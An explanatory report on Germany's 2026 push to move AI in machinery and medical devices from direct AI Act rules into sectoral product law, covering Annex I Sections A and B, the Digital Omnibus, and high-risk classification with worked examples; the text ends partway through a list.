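# Germany's 2026 proposal to move machinery and medical devices out of the AI Act into sectoral law

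## What does EU law ask of a machine or medical device that contains AI?

In spring 2026 the German government pressed for each sector's safety law, rather than direct rules in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to govern AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Ten member states objected. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, then moved machinery into the sectoral regime. But medical devices stayed under the AI Act, and a separate bill would move them.

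A company that sells a machine or medical device containing AI has to deal with both product-safety law and the AI Act. Product-safety law is older, and most of the AI Act's tools come from it.

### How product-safety law works

EU safety laws for most industrial and consumer goods follow a common pattern called the New Legislative Framework. Each law covers one kind of product and sets essential requirements, which are results the product must achieve. For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly, but the designer decides how to prevent that.

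Harmonised standards set out the technical detail. The European Commission requests them from the European standardisation organisations, whose committees rely heavily on industry experts. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who takes another technical approach has to prove from scratch that the result satisfies the law, so a missing standard can hold up a whole industry.

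Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. For many products the manufacturer does this alone, by testing the product, compiling a technical file and signing a declaration of conformity. For products the legislator considers more dangerous, a notified body must take part. Notified bodies are independent testing organisations designated by a member state, often private companies such as the German TÜV firms. Depending on the procedure, the notified body examines a specimen of the product, its design file or the manufacturer's quality management system (the documented procedures for controlling design, testing, production and monitoring), and then grants or refuses a certificate.

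The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking. This is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that require the marking, though many buyers take it for an official seal of quality. No public authority needs to have seen the product first. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall them. In Germany, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices does this work for medical devices at federal level, alongside authorities in the states (Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau, 2026, *AI based medical devices*).

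### The three product laws at issue

EU law defines machinery roughly as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, powered by something other than human or animal effort. Examples include packaging lines, industrial robots and robotic lawnmowers. The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) still governs them, and the Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces it from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of ordinary machines carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The new Regulation requires a notified body for a short list of products, including safety components and machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour produced by machine learning.

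The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745) has applied since May 2021. It covers products, including software, that their manufacturers intend for medical purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes from I (lowest) to III (highest). Manufacturers need clinical evidence that a device is safe and works as they claim, and they must also involve a notified body for every class above I.

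The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/746) covers tests on body samples such as blood or tissue. It has applied since May 2022, with long transition periods for older tests. Software that counts abnormal cells on a digitised tissue slide falls under the IVDR, while software that reads X-ray images falls under the MDR. The IVDR sorts tests into classes A to D, and most tests above class A likewise need a notified body.

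### The layers of the AI Act

Shaverdov and colleagues trace the design of the AI Act to the New Legislative Framework, and the Act's definitions reflect that origin. They cover conformity assessment, notified bodies, harmonised standards and the CE marking, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Unlike the product laws, the Act is horizontal, meaning that it covers AI across all sectors. Its heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. For AI sold inside a product, the provider is usually the product's manufacturer. A factory or hospital that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

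The AI Act's requirements depend on risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition in workplaces. Companies may sell high-risk AI systems only if the systems meet a detailed set of requirements. The transparency duties are lighter. Under Article 50, the Commission explains, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Most AI systems fall into none of these three categories, but some fall into more than one. For example, the provider of a high-risk medical device that questions patients through a chatbot would also have transparency duties.

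### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems are set out in seven articles. Two invented products illustrate them. One is a robot arm that works beside people on an assembly line and uses a trained vision model to slow down when someone comes near. The other is a program that marks suspected tumours on mammograms. As the law stands, the seven articles will apply directly to the mammography program, but for the robot they now serve as the model for rules that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation.

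**Risk management.** *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, describes a process that runs throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revises the assessment with data from systems already in use. The provider must design risks out as far as is technically feasible and address the rest through controls, information and training. Tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The robot's maker would have to ask whether the vision model recognises a worker who is crouching or half hidden behind a crate, and decide before testing how often it may miss one.

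**Data governance.** The provider must train, validate and test the system on data that suit its purpose, sufficiently represent the people concerned, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, the provider must also look for and address biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must suit the setting in which people will use the system. If the provider had trained the mammography program mainly on images of older women taken on one make of scanner, it would have to find and address that gap before selling the program to clinics with younger patients and other equipment.

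**Documentation.** Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that lets authorities and notified bodies judge whether the system complies. For the mammography program, this would include how the developers built the model, what data they used and how they tested it. The 2026 amendments allow small and mid-sized companies to use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

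**Logging.** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three uses for the logs: identifying when the system may present a risk, following its performance after sale, and monitoring its operation. After a collision on the assembly line, an investigator should be able to tell from the logs whether the robot's vision model failed to detect the worker or detected the worker too late.

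**Transparency to the deployer.** *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that a deployer be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. For example, a radiologist who sees a suspicion score of 80 next to a shadow on an image needs to know whether the score is a probability of cancer or only a ranking, and for which patients the provider has tested the system. This duty is separate from the public-facing ones in Article 50.

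**Human oversight.** People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it runs, through features that the provider builds in, measures that the deployer takes, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A robot arm holding a heavy part, for example, must not let go when it stops. Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider of the mammography program has to design it so that a radiologist stays aware of that tendency and can disregard or override the result.

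The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system should withstand faults in itself and its surroundings, which for the robot could be a dirty lens or changing light. It should also resist attacks specific to AI, such as inputs crafted to make the model err or tampering with its training data. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs are reused as training data.

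Much of this will be familiar to engineers who work under the Machinery Regulation or the MDR, since both laws also require risk assessment and technical documentation. Article 9 of the AI Act allows providers that have risk-management duties under other EU law to combine the two processes. The AI Act also covers representative data, automation bias and fundamental rights, which are less common subjects in a product safety law.

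### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be classed as high-risk either as a product or because of its use. Article 6(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, sets two conditions for the product route, and both must hold. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The vision model in the robot arm could meet the first condition as a safety component, and the mammography program could meet it as a product, since it is itself a medical device. A machine or device does not become high-risk merely because it contains machine learning, as Shaverdov and colleagues point out for medical devices.

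The other route, Article 6(2), covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Commission's overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. These systems do not have to be part of a physical product. Germany's proposal concerned the product route.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two lists of product laws, and how far the AI Act applies to a product depends on which list its law is on. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows both lists with the July 2026 changes marked. Before those changes, Section A contained twelve laws, all based on the New Legislative Framework. They covered machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Section B contained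 eight laws, on cars and other motor vehicles, motorcycles, tractors, marine equipment, railways, drones and aviation security.

Both the AI Act and the sectoral law apply to a Section A product. A provider of high-risk AI in a lift, for example, must comply with the lift directive, Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and the Act's other duties for providers. Most of the AI Act does not apply to a Section B product. Under Article 2(2), the only parts that apply are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and a group of amending and final provisions. The articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes) also apply once the sectoral law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. AI that controls a car's emergency braking can therefore be "high-risk" under the Act even though its maker has no direct obligations under Articles 9 to 15.

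The European Parliament and Council expect the sectoral laws in Section B to incorporate requirements corresponding to those of the AI Act "in due course". Until then, the existing vehicle or aviation rules apply without them. Under Section A, the AI Act itself binds the provider from a fixed date, whereas under Section B the AI rules apply only once they are written into the sectoral law.

In July 2026 the legislators deleted the Machinery Directive from Section A and added its successor, the Machinery Regulation, to Section B. That left eleven laws in Section A, including the MDR and IVDR.

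### When the duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in products. Neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready in time, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the duties once standards or other guidance became available, with final deadlines if they did not. Parliament and Council made those deadlines the fixed start dates instead. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first of the original dates.

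| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; a ninth prohibition, on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged; generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems, listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
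| High-risk systems, products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

No manufacturer of a machine or medical device has yet had to comply with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, so both sides in the 2026 debate were forecasting the burdens and protections those articles would bring. The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation must now apply by 2 August 2028.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the duties begin may also keep selling that model without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. A mammography program launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale in its original form without an AI Act assessment. But software rarely goes unchanged for long, and the first significant change to the design would make the full set of requirements apply.

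## What did Germany propose in spring 2026?

The proposal most closely associated with Germany would have moved whole product laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Legally, it was the European Parliament's proposal, adopted on 26 March 2026. A month earlier, the German government had drafted a narrower proposal for a priority clause. Where a sectoral law already covered the same matters as the AI Act, a manufacturer who complied with the sectoral law would count as complying with both. In April, while Parliament's amendment was under negotiation, Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further and called for freeing industrial AI from the Act's constraints "if possible".

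### The position paper of October 2025

On 23 October 2025, before the Commission had published the Digital Omnibus on AI, the German government submitted a position paper on EU digital law. According to *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, the government wanted to delay the high-risk duties by a year, extend the relief for microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies, and delete the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must carry out before using a high-risk system.

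The paper made a modest request on products. It asked for consistent terms across EU laws, citing differences between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as an example. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) summarised the government's aims as more clarity, less overlap and harmonised legislation. Those aims are compatible with a transfer to Section B, but heise online's account of the paper mentions neither such a request nor medical devices.

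### The priority clause of February 2026

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November. Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2026, then circulated a series of compromise texts. Germany sent written comments on 16 January and commented again on the second compromise text by the 26 February deadline. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a restricted working paper, contains the replies from 21 member states in that round.

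Germany complained there that the Presidency had not yet taken up its proposal for a *lex specialis* rule, so the idea dates from before February. Under the *lex specialis* principle, a specific law takes precedence over a general one. Germany wanted to add this rule to the AI Act as a new Article 8(2a).

The clause would have applied to products under any law in Section A. If the sectoral law had specific provisions "with the same objective" as an AI Act duty, and the manufacturer met them, the AI Act duty would be "deemed to be fulfilled". Where the sectoral law had no such provisions, the AI Act duty would still apply. The conformity assessment would follow the sectoral procedure. The clause covered the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, the other obligations of providers and deployers, and the rules on monitoring after sale, incident reports and enforcement.

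Under Germany's draft, the provider of the mammography program from the previous section could have relied on the risk management process that the MDR requires instead of also meeting Article 9 of the AI Act. The Act's rule on automation bias would still have applied unless the provider could point to an MDR provision with the same objective. The draft did not settle who would judge whether the objectives matched, or how close they had to be.

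Spain supported the idea but proposed a stricter test. A sectoral law would replace an AI Act requirement only if it covered that requirement "at least at the same level of detail". The difference matters most where sectoral law is general. For example, a rule that software must be reliable arguably has the same objective as Article 15, but it does not specifically address tampered training data or feedback loops. Such a rule might have replaced Article 15 under Germany's wording, but not under Spain's.

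Germany gave the MDR and IVDR as its main example. It was more tentative about other industries, and wrote that after recent questions from industrial companies, it was still examining what the rules meant for them. But it proposed easing one specific requirement for machinery. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to run a quality management system. A provider who had followed the procedure in Annex IX of the Machinery Regulation, in which a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, would have satisfied most of Article 17. The provider would still have had to meet the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Germany also pointed out that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" and "substantial modification" differently.

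Germany made two further suggestions that would have helped manufacturers in several sectors. The first would have let providers leave out of their risk analysis any fundamental rights that the system's purpose obviously did not directly affect, or that sectoral law already protected. For example, the maker of a sensor that checks whether a machine's guard door is shut would not have had to consider freedom of expression. The second would have given providers of generative AI meant solely for industrial use until 2 August 2027 to start marking its output.

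Germany opposed loosening some of the rules. When the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems on the Annex III list that they judged not to be high-risk, Germany objected because the authorities would lose track of which systems were in use.

None of these suggestions moved a law from one section to the other. The priority clause applied only to laws listed in Section A, so it presupposed that the product laws would stay there. Germany's entry on Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, concerned research. Its entries on the annexes dealt with registration data, credit scoring and the codes that describe what a notified body may assess.

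Finland did raise the transfer in the same round of comments. It noted that Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, wanted to move all of Section A to Section B. Finland thought this could cut unnecessary paperwork, but wrote that a shift away from horizontal regulation "requires discussion". It supported the transfer for medical devices, which the Commission had proposed in a separate bill in December 2025. Governments therefore already had the option before them when Germany chose to ask for a priority clause.

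Germany also joined France, Italy, Spain, Poland and five other countries in asking the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. These ten countries are a different group from the ten that objected to the transfer.

### Parliament's amendment

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had left both lists in Annex I unchanged and tried to reduce duplication by simplifying procedures. A testing organisation could apply once to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a sectoral law, where the sectoral law provided for this. A provider could build the AI Act's quality management requirements into the system that sectoral law already required. If a product was high-risk both as a product and because of its use, the provider would follow the sectoral conformity assessment.

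The Presidency kept this approach in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) of 5 March, eight days before the Council settled its negotiating mandate. The text also addressed one of Germany's complaints. The Commission's draft gave notified bodies already working under sectoral law 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act, and Germany had asked what would happen to bodies that wanted to apply later. The new text allowed applications at any time and made the 18 months a period in which existing notified bodies could assess high-risk AI under certain conditions.

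Parliament's amendment of 26 March instead moved all of Section A into Section B, which would have changed the regime for all twelve product laws at once. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by ZVEI, the German association of electrical and digital manufacturers, calls this "merger" one of the central proposals in the Omnibus. ZVEI described it as a technical change that would anchor the AI requirements for industrial products in sectoral safety law and spare industrial robots a double assessment. It was technical in that it rearranged two lists, but those lists determine whether Articles 9 to 15 bind a manufacturer directly.

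The amendment also covered consumer products in Section A, such as toys, recreational craft and gas appliances.

The four texts differ most in how they treat an AI Act requirement that sectoral law already covers, and one that it does not:

| Text | Section A laws | Sectoral law has a matching rule | Sectoral law has no matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Stay in Section A | Both laws apply, with some shared procedures | The AI Act applies directly |
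| Germany, February 2026 | Stay in Section A | Meeting the sectoral rule is enough | The AI Act applies directly |
| Council Presidency, 5 March 2026 | Stay in Section A | Both laws apply, with some shared procedures | The AI Act applies directly |
| Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Move to Section B | The sectoral rule applies | No direct duty until sectoral law adds a rule |

For a requirement covered by both the AI Act and sectoral law, Germany's clause and Parliament's amendment would have had much the same result. They differ in the last column. Where sectoral law didn't cover a requirement, Germany would have kept the AI Act as a fallback, while Parliament's amendment would have removed that fallback until someone wrote new sectoral rules.

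### Why the exemption was only partial

After a transfer, the robot arm's vision model could still have counted as high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 would no longer have bound its maker directly. Those articles also influence the sectoral rules in Section B. For example, the AI Act amended the EU's main aviation safety law, which was already in Section B, so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. Other Section B laws are to follow "in due course". Under the Presidency's text of 5 March, if a member state lets companies test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before the sectoral rules exist, the tests should use Articles 8 to 15 as their benchmark.

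The exemption is also limited to AI that is high-risk by the product route. A machine builder that also sold software for ranking job applicants would still have to meet the AI Act's full requirements for that software, because Annex III covers it.

The sectoral rules that follow a transfer therefore largely determine how many of the AI Act's requirements still apply. An obligation to take requirements "into account" leaves the Commission some discretion over their content, and "in due course" sets no deadline. A manufacturer could face nearly the same duties under another law, or could go for years without them.

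### Merz in Hanover and the reply to the Bundesrat

Merz had signalled support for industry's requests before Parliament voted. After an EU summit in March, he spoke of "a fairly extensive list of proposals coming from industry" and promised that the revision would include many of them, according to osna.fm's *German Chancellor Merz Calls for Full Overhaul of EU AI Rules*. He did not say which ones.

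Merz made his best-known statement on 19 April, when he opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair. In the translation in heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, he promised to make EU rules on AI easier and, "if possible", to free industrial AI from the "too narrow corset" of the present regulation. Rinke and Burger (2026) also reported for Reuters, in *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, that he wanted more regulatory freedom for industrial AI than for consumer AI.

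This went further than the February draft, which would have kept industrial AI within the AI Act. But Merz named no product law in the passages either outlet reported, and "industrial AI" is not a legal category. His contrast between industry and consumers also does not match Annex I, since Parliament's amendment would have moved toys along with industrial robots.

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger spoke at the fair the next day. BVDW and eco, two associations of digital companies, recalled both appearances in a letter to Merz and Wildberger, *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!* (2026). According to the letter, the two men had stressed AI's importance for jobs and competitiveness and wanted to bring it quickly into Germany's core industries and smaller firms. These remarks show enthusiasm for industrial AI but do not amount to a position on Annex I.

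The federal government made a more careful statement on 21 April. It was replying to a December resolution in which the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, called for a review of the EU's AI rules. The government wrote that it had consistently pressed for clarification and simplification in heavily regulated industries and for an end to double regulation (Bundesregierung, 2026). It wanted conformity assessments to follow existing sectoral procedures "where applicable", partly to avoid bottlenecks at notified bodies. It also said that its proposals would not lower the AI Act's level of protection.

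The government mentioned neither machinery nor medical devices in this reply, and did not refer to Section B. It noted that its view on deleting the fundamental rights impact assessment largely matched Parliament's in the current negotiations. It made no such comment about Parliament's plan for Annex I, although that amendment bore most directly on double regulation. Its wording on conformity assessment is at least as consistent with the priority clause as with a transfer.

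Some companies were still seeking the government's support for the transfer at that point. On the day of the reply, Siemens Healthineers, a German maker of medical technology, wrote to an official in the digital ministry, asking the ministry to back moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B (Pfister, 2026, *Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act*). It is unclear from the letter what the ministry had already decided.

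By the end of April, press reports placed Merz firmly on Parliament's side. The European People's Party, the centre-right group in Parliament that includes Merz's Christian Democrats, wanted to remove most industrial AI, such as AI in medical technology and mechanical engineering, from the AI Act's scope. According to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*, Merz shared that demand. His public support is the main reason to call the transfer a German proposal. The case for calling the priority clause a German proposal is stronger because the government's written submissions support it.

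### The split in the coalition

Merz's junior coalition partner, the Social Democratic Party (SPD), disagreed with him and wanted to keep a single framework for AI across sectors. Before negotiations, its lawmakers wrote to German members of the European Parliament, urging them to oppose changes that would weaken that framework. They argued that exemptions for particular sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, especially for consumers, according to *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, in which the civil-society project CADE summarizes a report by the news outlet Euractiv.

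The SPD's concern for consumers is easier to understand because Parliament's version covered Section A products for homes and children as well as factory machinery. An exemption limited to factory machinery would have mainly affected workers. The SPD's objection applies less clearly to the February clause, which would have left the AI Act in force wherever sectoral law had no equivalent.

The letter went to the institution where the transfer had a majority. In the Council, where Germany is one of 27 members, the member states had by 23 April rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026).

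## Would the AI still be classed as high-risk?

Most AI in these products would still be classed as high-risk, because Article 6(1), the AI Act's classification rule for products, still applies after a product law moves to Section B. However, most of the duties attached to that class would no longer bind the AI's provider directly. The July 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component", which takes some systems out of the high-risk class whichever section their product law is in.

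The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of the rule. The Commission released it for consultation on 19 May, before the amendments, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Such guidelines are not binding. The companion chapter on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's reading, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

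### A safety component, or a product in its own right

The first of Article 6(1)'s two conditions is that the AI is itself a product covered by an Annex I law or is a safety component of such a product.

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would cause danger. Whether it has a safety function depends on what the provider intends, as shown in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider's intent is irrelevant to the second test, which considers only the effects of failure.

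The European Commission uses household gas appliances to illustrate which AI counts as a safety component. AI that tunes a burner to save energy counts if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though it has no safety purpose. AI that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill. A purely theoretical chance of harm is not enough for AI to qualify.

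The Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does, as a part that is sold separately and that the machine does not need in order to work. Under the Commission's draft, providers are to ignore such sectoral definitions when they apply Article 6(1). A vision model that a robot maker builds into its own robot can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under machinery law. Germany complained about this mismatch in February, and the July amendments did not remove it.

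### A product that needs outside assessment

The second condition is that the product is "required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". The AI Act leaves it to sectoral law to determine which products need one, so the same AI technique can be high-risk in one product and not in another.

| Product | Who assesses it under sectoral law | Second condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery in Annex I, Part A of the Machinery Regulation | Always a notified body | Yes |
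| Machinery in Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer alone, if it follows standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body | Yes, according to the European Commission |
| All other machinery | The manufacturer alone | No |
| Medical devices in class I | The manufacturer alone, unless the device is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument | No, with the same exceptions |
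| Medical devices in classes IIa, IIb and III | A notified body | Yes |

Only two of the six entries in Part A concern AI. They cover safety components and embedded systems whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other four cover products such as the lifts that raise cars in a garage.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before sale. Developers train most models on the market, fix their parameters and then ship them, as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out. Intertek favours a "capability-based" reading, under which such a model could still count as self-evolving because the timing of the learning is not decisive. Intertek would gain business from a broad reading.

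The text better fits a narrower reading, in which not every trained model counts as self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French engineering reference, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model counted as self-evolving, the second property would add nothing. An early draft of the list covered any machinery with embedded AI that ensures safety functions, but the legislators later chose more limited wording. The European Parliament and Council also require manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which suggests that the term refers to behaviour that changes after sale.

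Part B has nineteen entries, including woodworking saws, some presses, and "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers of these products can avoid third-party assessment by a notified body if they follow the relevant standards. On a literal reading, a manufacturer who does so is not "required" to undergo that assessment, so the AI would not be high-risk.

The European Commission rejects that reading. It considers it decisive that the law subjects these products to extra scrutiny, either from a notified body or through standards that the manufacturer must follow to assess the product alone. Otherwise, manufacturers could change the risk class of their own AI by choosing a different procedure. The Commission cites the EU's 2025 toy safety law, where a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) takes the same approach.

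The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also supports this view. One of its recitals states that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need a notified body, and that its manufacturer may still use standards where sectoral law offers that option. This assumes that AI can be high-risk even in a product that only its manufacturer assesses. The recital concerns laws in Section A, but Article 6(1) has the same wording for both sections.

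The risk class of medical software usually depends on Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa or IIb, and other medical software is class I.

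The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of official answers on how medical device law and the AI Act fit together, links these classes to Article 6(1). Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reproduces the document's table, which shows the medical device results given above. King & Spalding, another law firm, explains that a device's class determines whether its AI is high-risk, but classing the AI as high-risk does not raise the device's medical class.

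### Four products put to the test

The vision model that makes the robot arm slow or stop near people clearly meets the first condition. The European Commission's own examples of safety components include a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or lower speed to prevent injury. That example does not cover the test's second condition.

Whether the model is high-risk depends on whether it keeps learning in use and who sells it. If it keeps learning in the customer's factory, it falls under Part A and is high-risk. If the robot maker builds in a frozen model, the robot is in neither Part A nor Part B on the narrow reading of "self-evolving". The maker can then assess the robot without a third party, and the model is not high-risk even though workers' safety depends on it. If another company sells the same frozen model as a separate device for detecting people,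 that device is in Part B and, on the Commission's reading, high-risk.

The dispute over frozen models therefore matters to the whole debate about machinery. A large share of AI safety functions in factories would be high-risk on the broad reading, whereas on the narrow one the AI Act's requirements would not have applied to many of the industrial robots discussed in the German debate, even without a transfer.

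A **predictive-maintenance tool** detects when a machine needs maintenance. The European Commission counts this as a safety function if neglecting the work could lead to physical harm, whether the AI is built into the machine or supplied as an add-on or remote service.

A tool that warns a garage that the load-bearing parts of a car lift are wearing out is high-risk, even if its model is frozen. Its purpose is to stop a car falling on a mechanic, and car lifts are in Part A whether or not they contain AI. The same software is not a safety component on a packaging line, where it predicts bearing failures that would only halt production. A tool that monitors the brakes of an ordinary robot is a safety component, but it is high-risk only if it is self-evolving or the robot needs outside assessment for another reason.

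A quality-control camera that looks for scratched casings or crooked labels does not meet the first condition because its purpose is unrelated to safety. If it malfunctions, a flawed product reaches a customer.

A camera that checks brake discs for cracks is a harder case, since a missed crack could injure a driver months later. The Commission's draft does not discuss this, but it ties the failure test to hazards associated with the product that contains the AI, which here is the inspection machine, not the disc. On that basis, the camera would still fall outside the definition. Even if a court disagreed, most inspection machines are on neither list in the Machinery Regulation, so the second condition would usually not be met.

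Software that flags suspected tumours on mammograms is a medical device in its own right, so it doesn't have to be a safety component to be high-risk. Radiologists use its output for diagnosis, which puts it in at least class IIa under Rule 11. A missed tumour can let a cancer spread, which points to class IIb or III. In all three classes, a notified body must take part in the conformity assessment, so the software is high-risk.

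### What a transfer to Section B switches off

Moving a product from Section A to Section B of Annex I would change neither condition for classing its AI as high-risk. Article 6(1) refers to Annex I as a whole, and the European Commission applies the same method to both sections. The move would change which provisions of the Act apply. Under Article 2(2), which the European Parliament and Council rewrote in July 2026, only the provisions listed in that article apply to high-risk AI in a Section B product.

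| Part of the AI Act | High-risk AI in a Section A product | High-risk AI in a Section B product |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6(1)) | Applies | Applies |
| Requirements for the system (Articles 8 to 15) | Apply | Do not apply directly |
| Duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers (Articles 16 to 26) | Apply | Do not apply directly |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Sectoral procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Sectoral procedure only |
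| Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Apply | Do not apply directly |
| Tests in real-world conditions | Allowed under Article 60 | Allowed under Article 60a, if the member state adopts a framework for them |
| Regulatory sandboxes (Articles 57 to 59) | Apply | Apply once sectoral law contains the high-risk requirements |
| Amendments to other laws, transitional rules and reviews (Articles 102 to 112) | Apply | Apply |

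The remaining provisions require little of a manufacturer. Most of Articles 102 to 112 amend other EU laws or require the Commission to review the Act. The maker of a robot with a self-learning vision model therefore still has to know that the model is high-risk, but the AI Act itself no longer requires them to test the model's training data or design it for human oversight. The factory that uses the robot also loses its direct duties as a deployer.

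Any other AI in the same machine stays under the AI Act's ordinary rules. If the robot's control panel has a chatbot that answers questions about error codes, the chatbot's provider must still make sure that operators know they are dealing with AI. Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts the high-risk vision model from more of the Act than the chatbot, because the word "only" also excludes the transparency duties in Article 50 and the prohibitions in Article 5. A court might be reluctant to exempt the model from the prohibitions.

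AI in machinery can still be classed as high-risk after the July change, although most of the direct duties that come with that class no longer apply to it. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Machinery Regulation, they told the Commission to add requirements there for AI systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(1)". Machinery AI must therefore still be in that class, because otherwise the new requirements would cover nothing.

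Manufacturers therefore still have a reason to classify their systems. A company that took the slogan literally might stop doing so and overlook new machinery rules that apply to it. Those rules depend on the same test, so a robot maker whose built-in model fails the second condition will not be covered by them either. The transfer changes nothing for the quality camera, which was never subject to the duties in Articles 9 to 15.

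If the MDR moved as well, the mammography program would still be a class IIa or higher device with high-risk AI, and a notified body would still assess it under the MDR. But Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act would no longer bind its provider directly.

### The narrower definition of safety component

The July amendments also changed who enters the class in the first place. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council explain that the old definition was unclear and risked making more AI high-risk than the level of risk justified. They made four changes:

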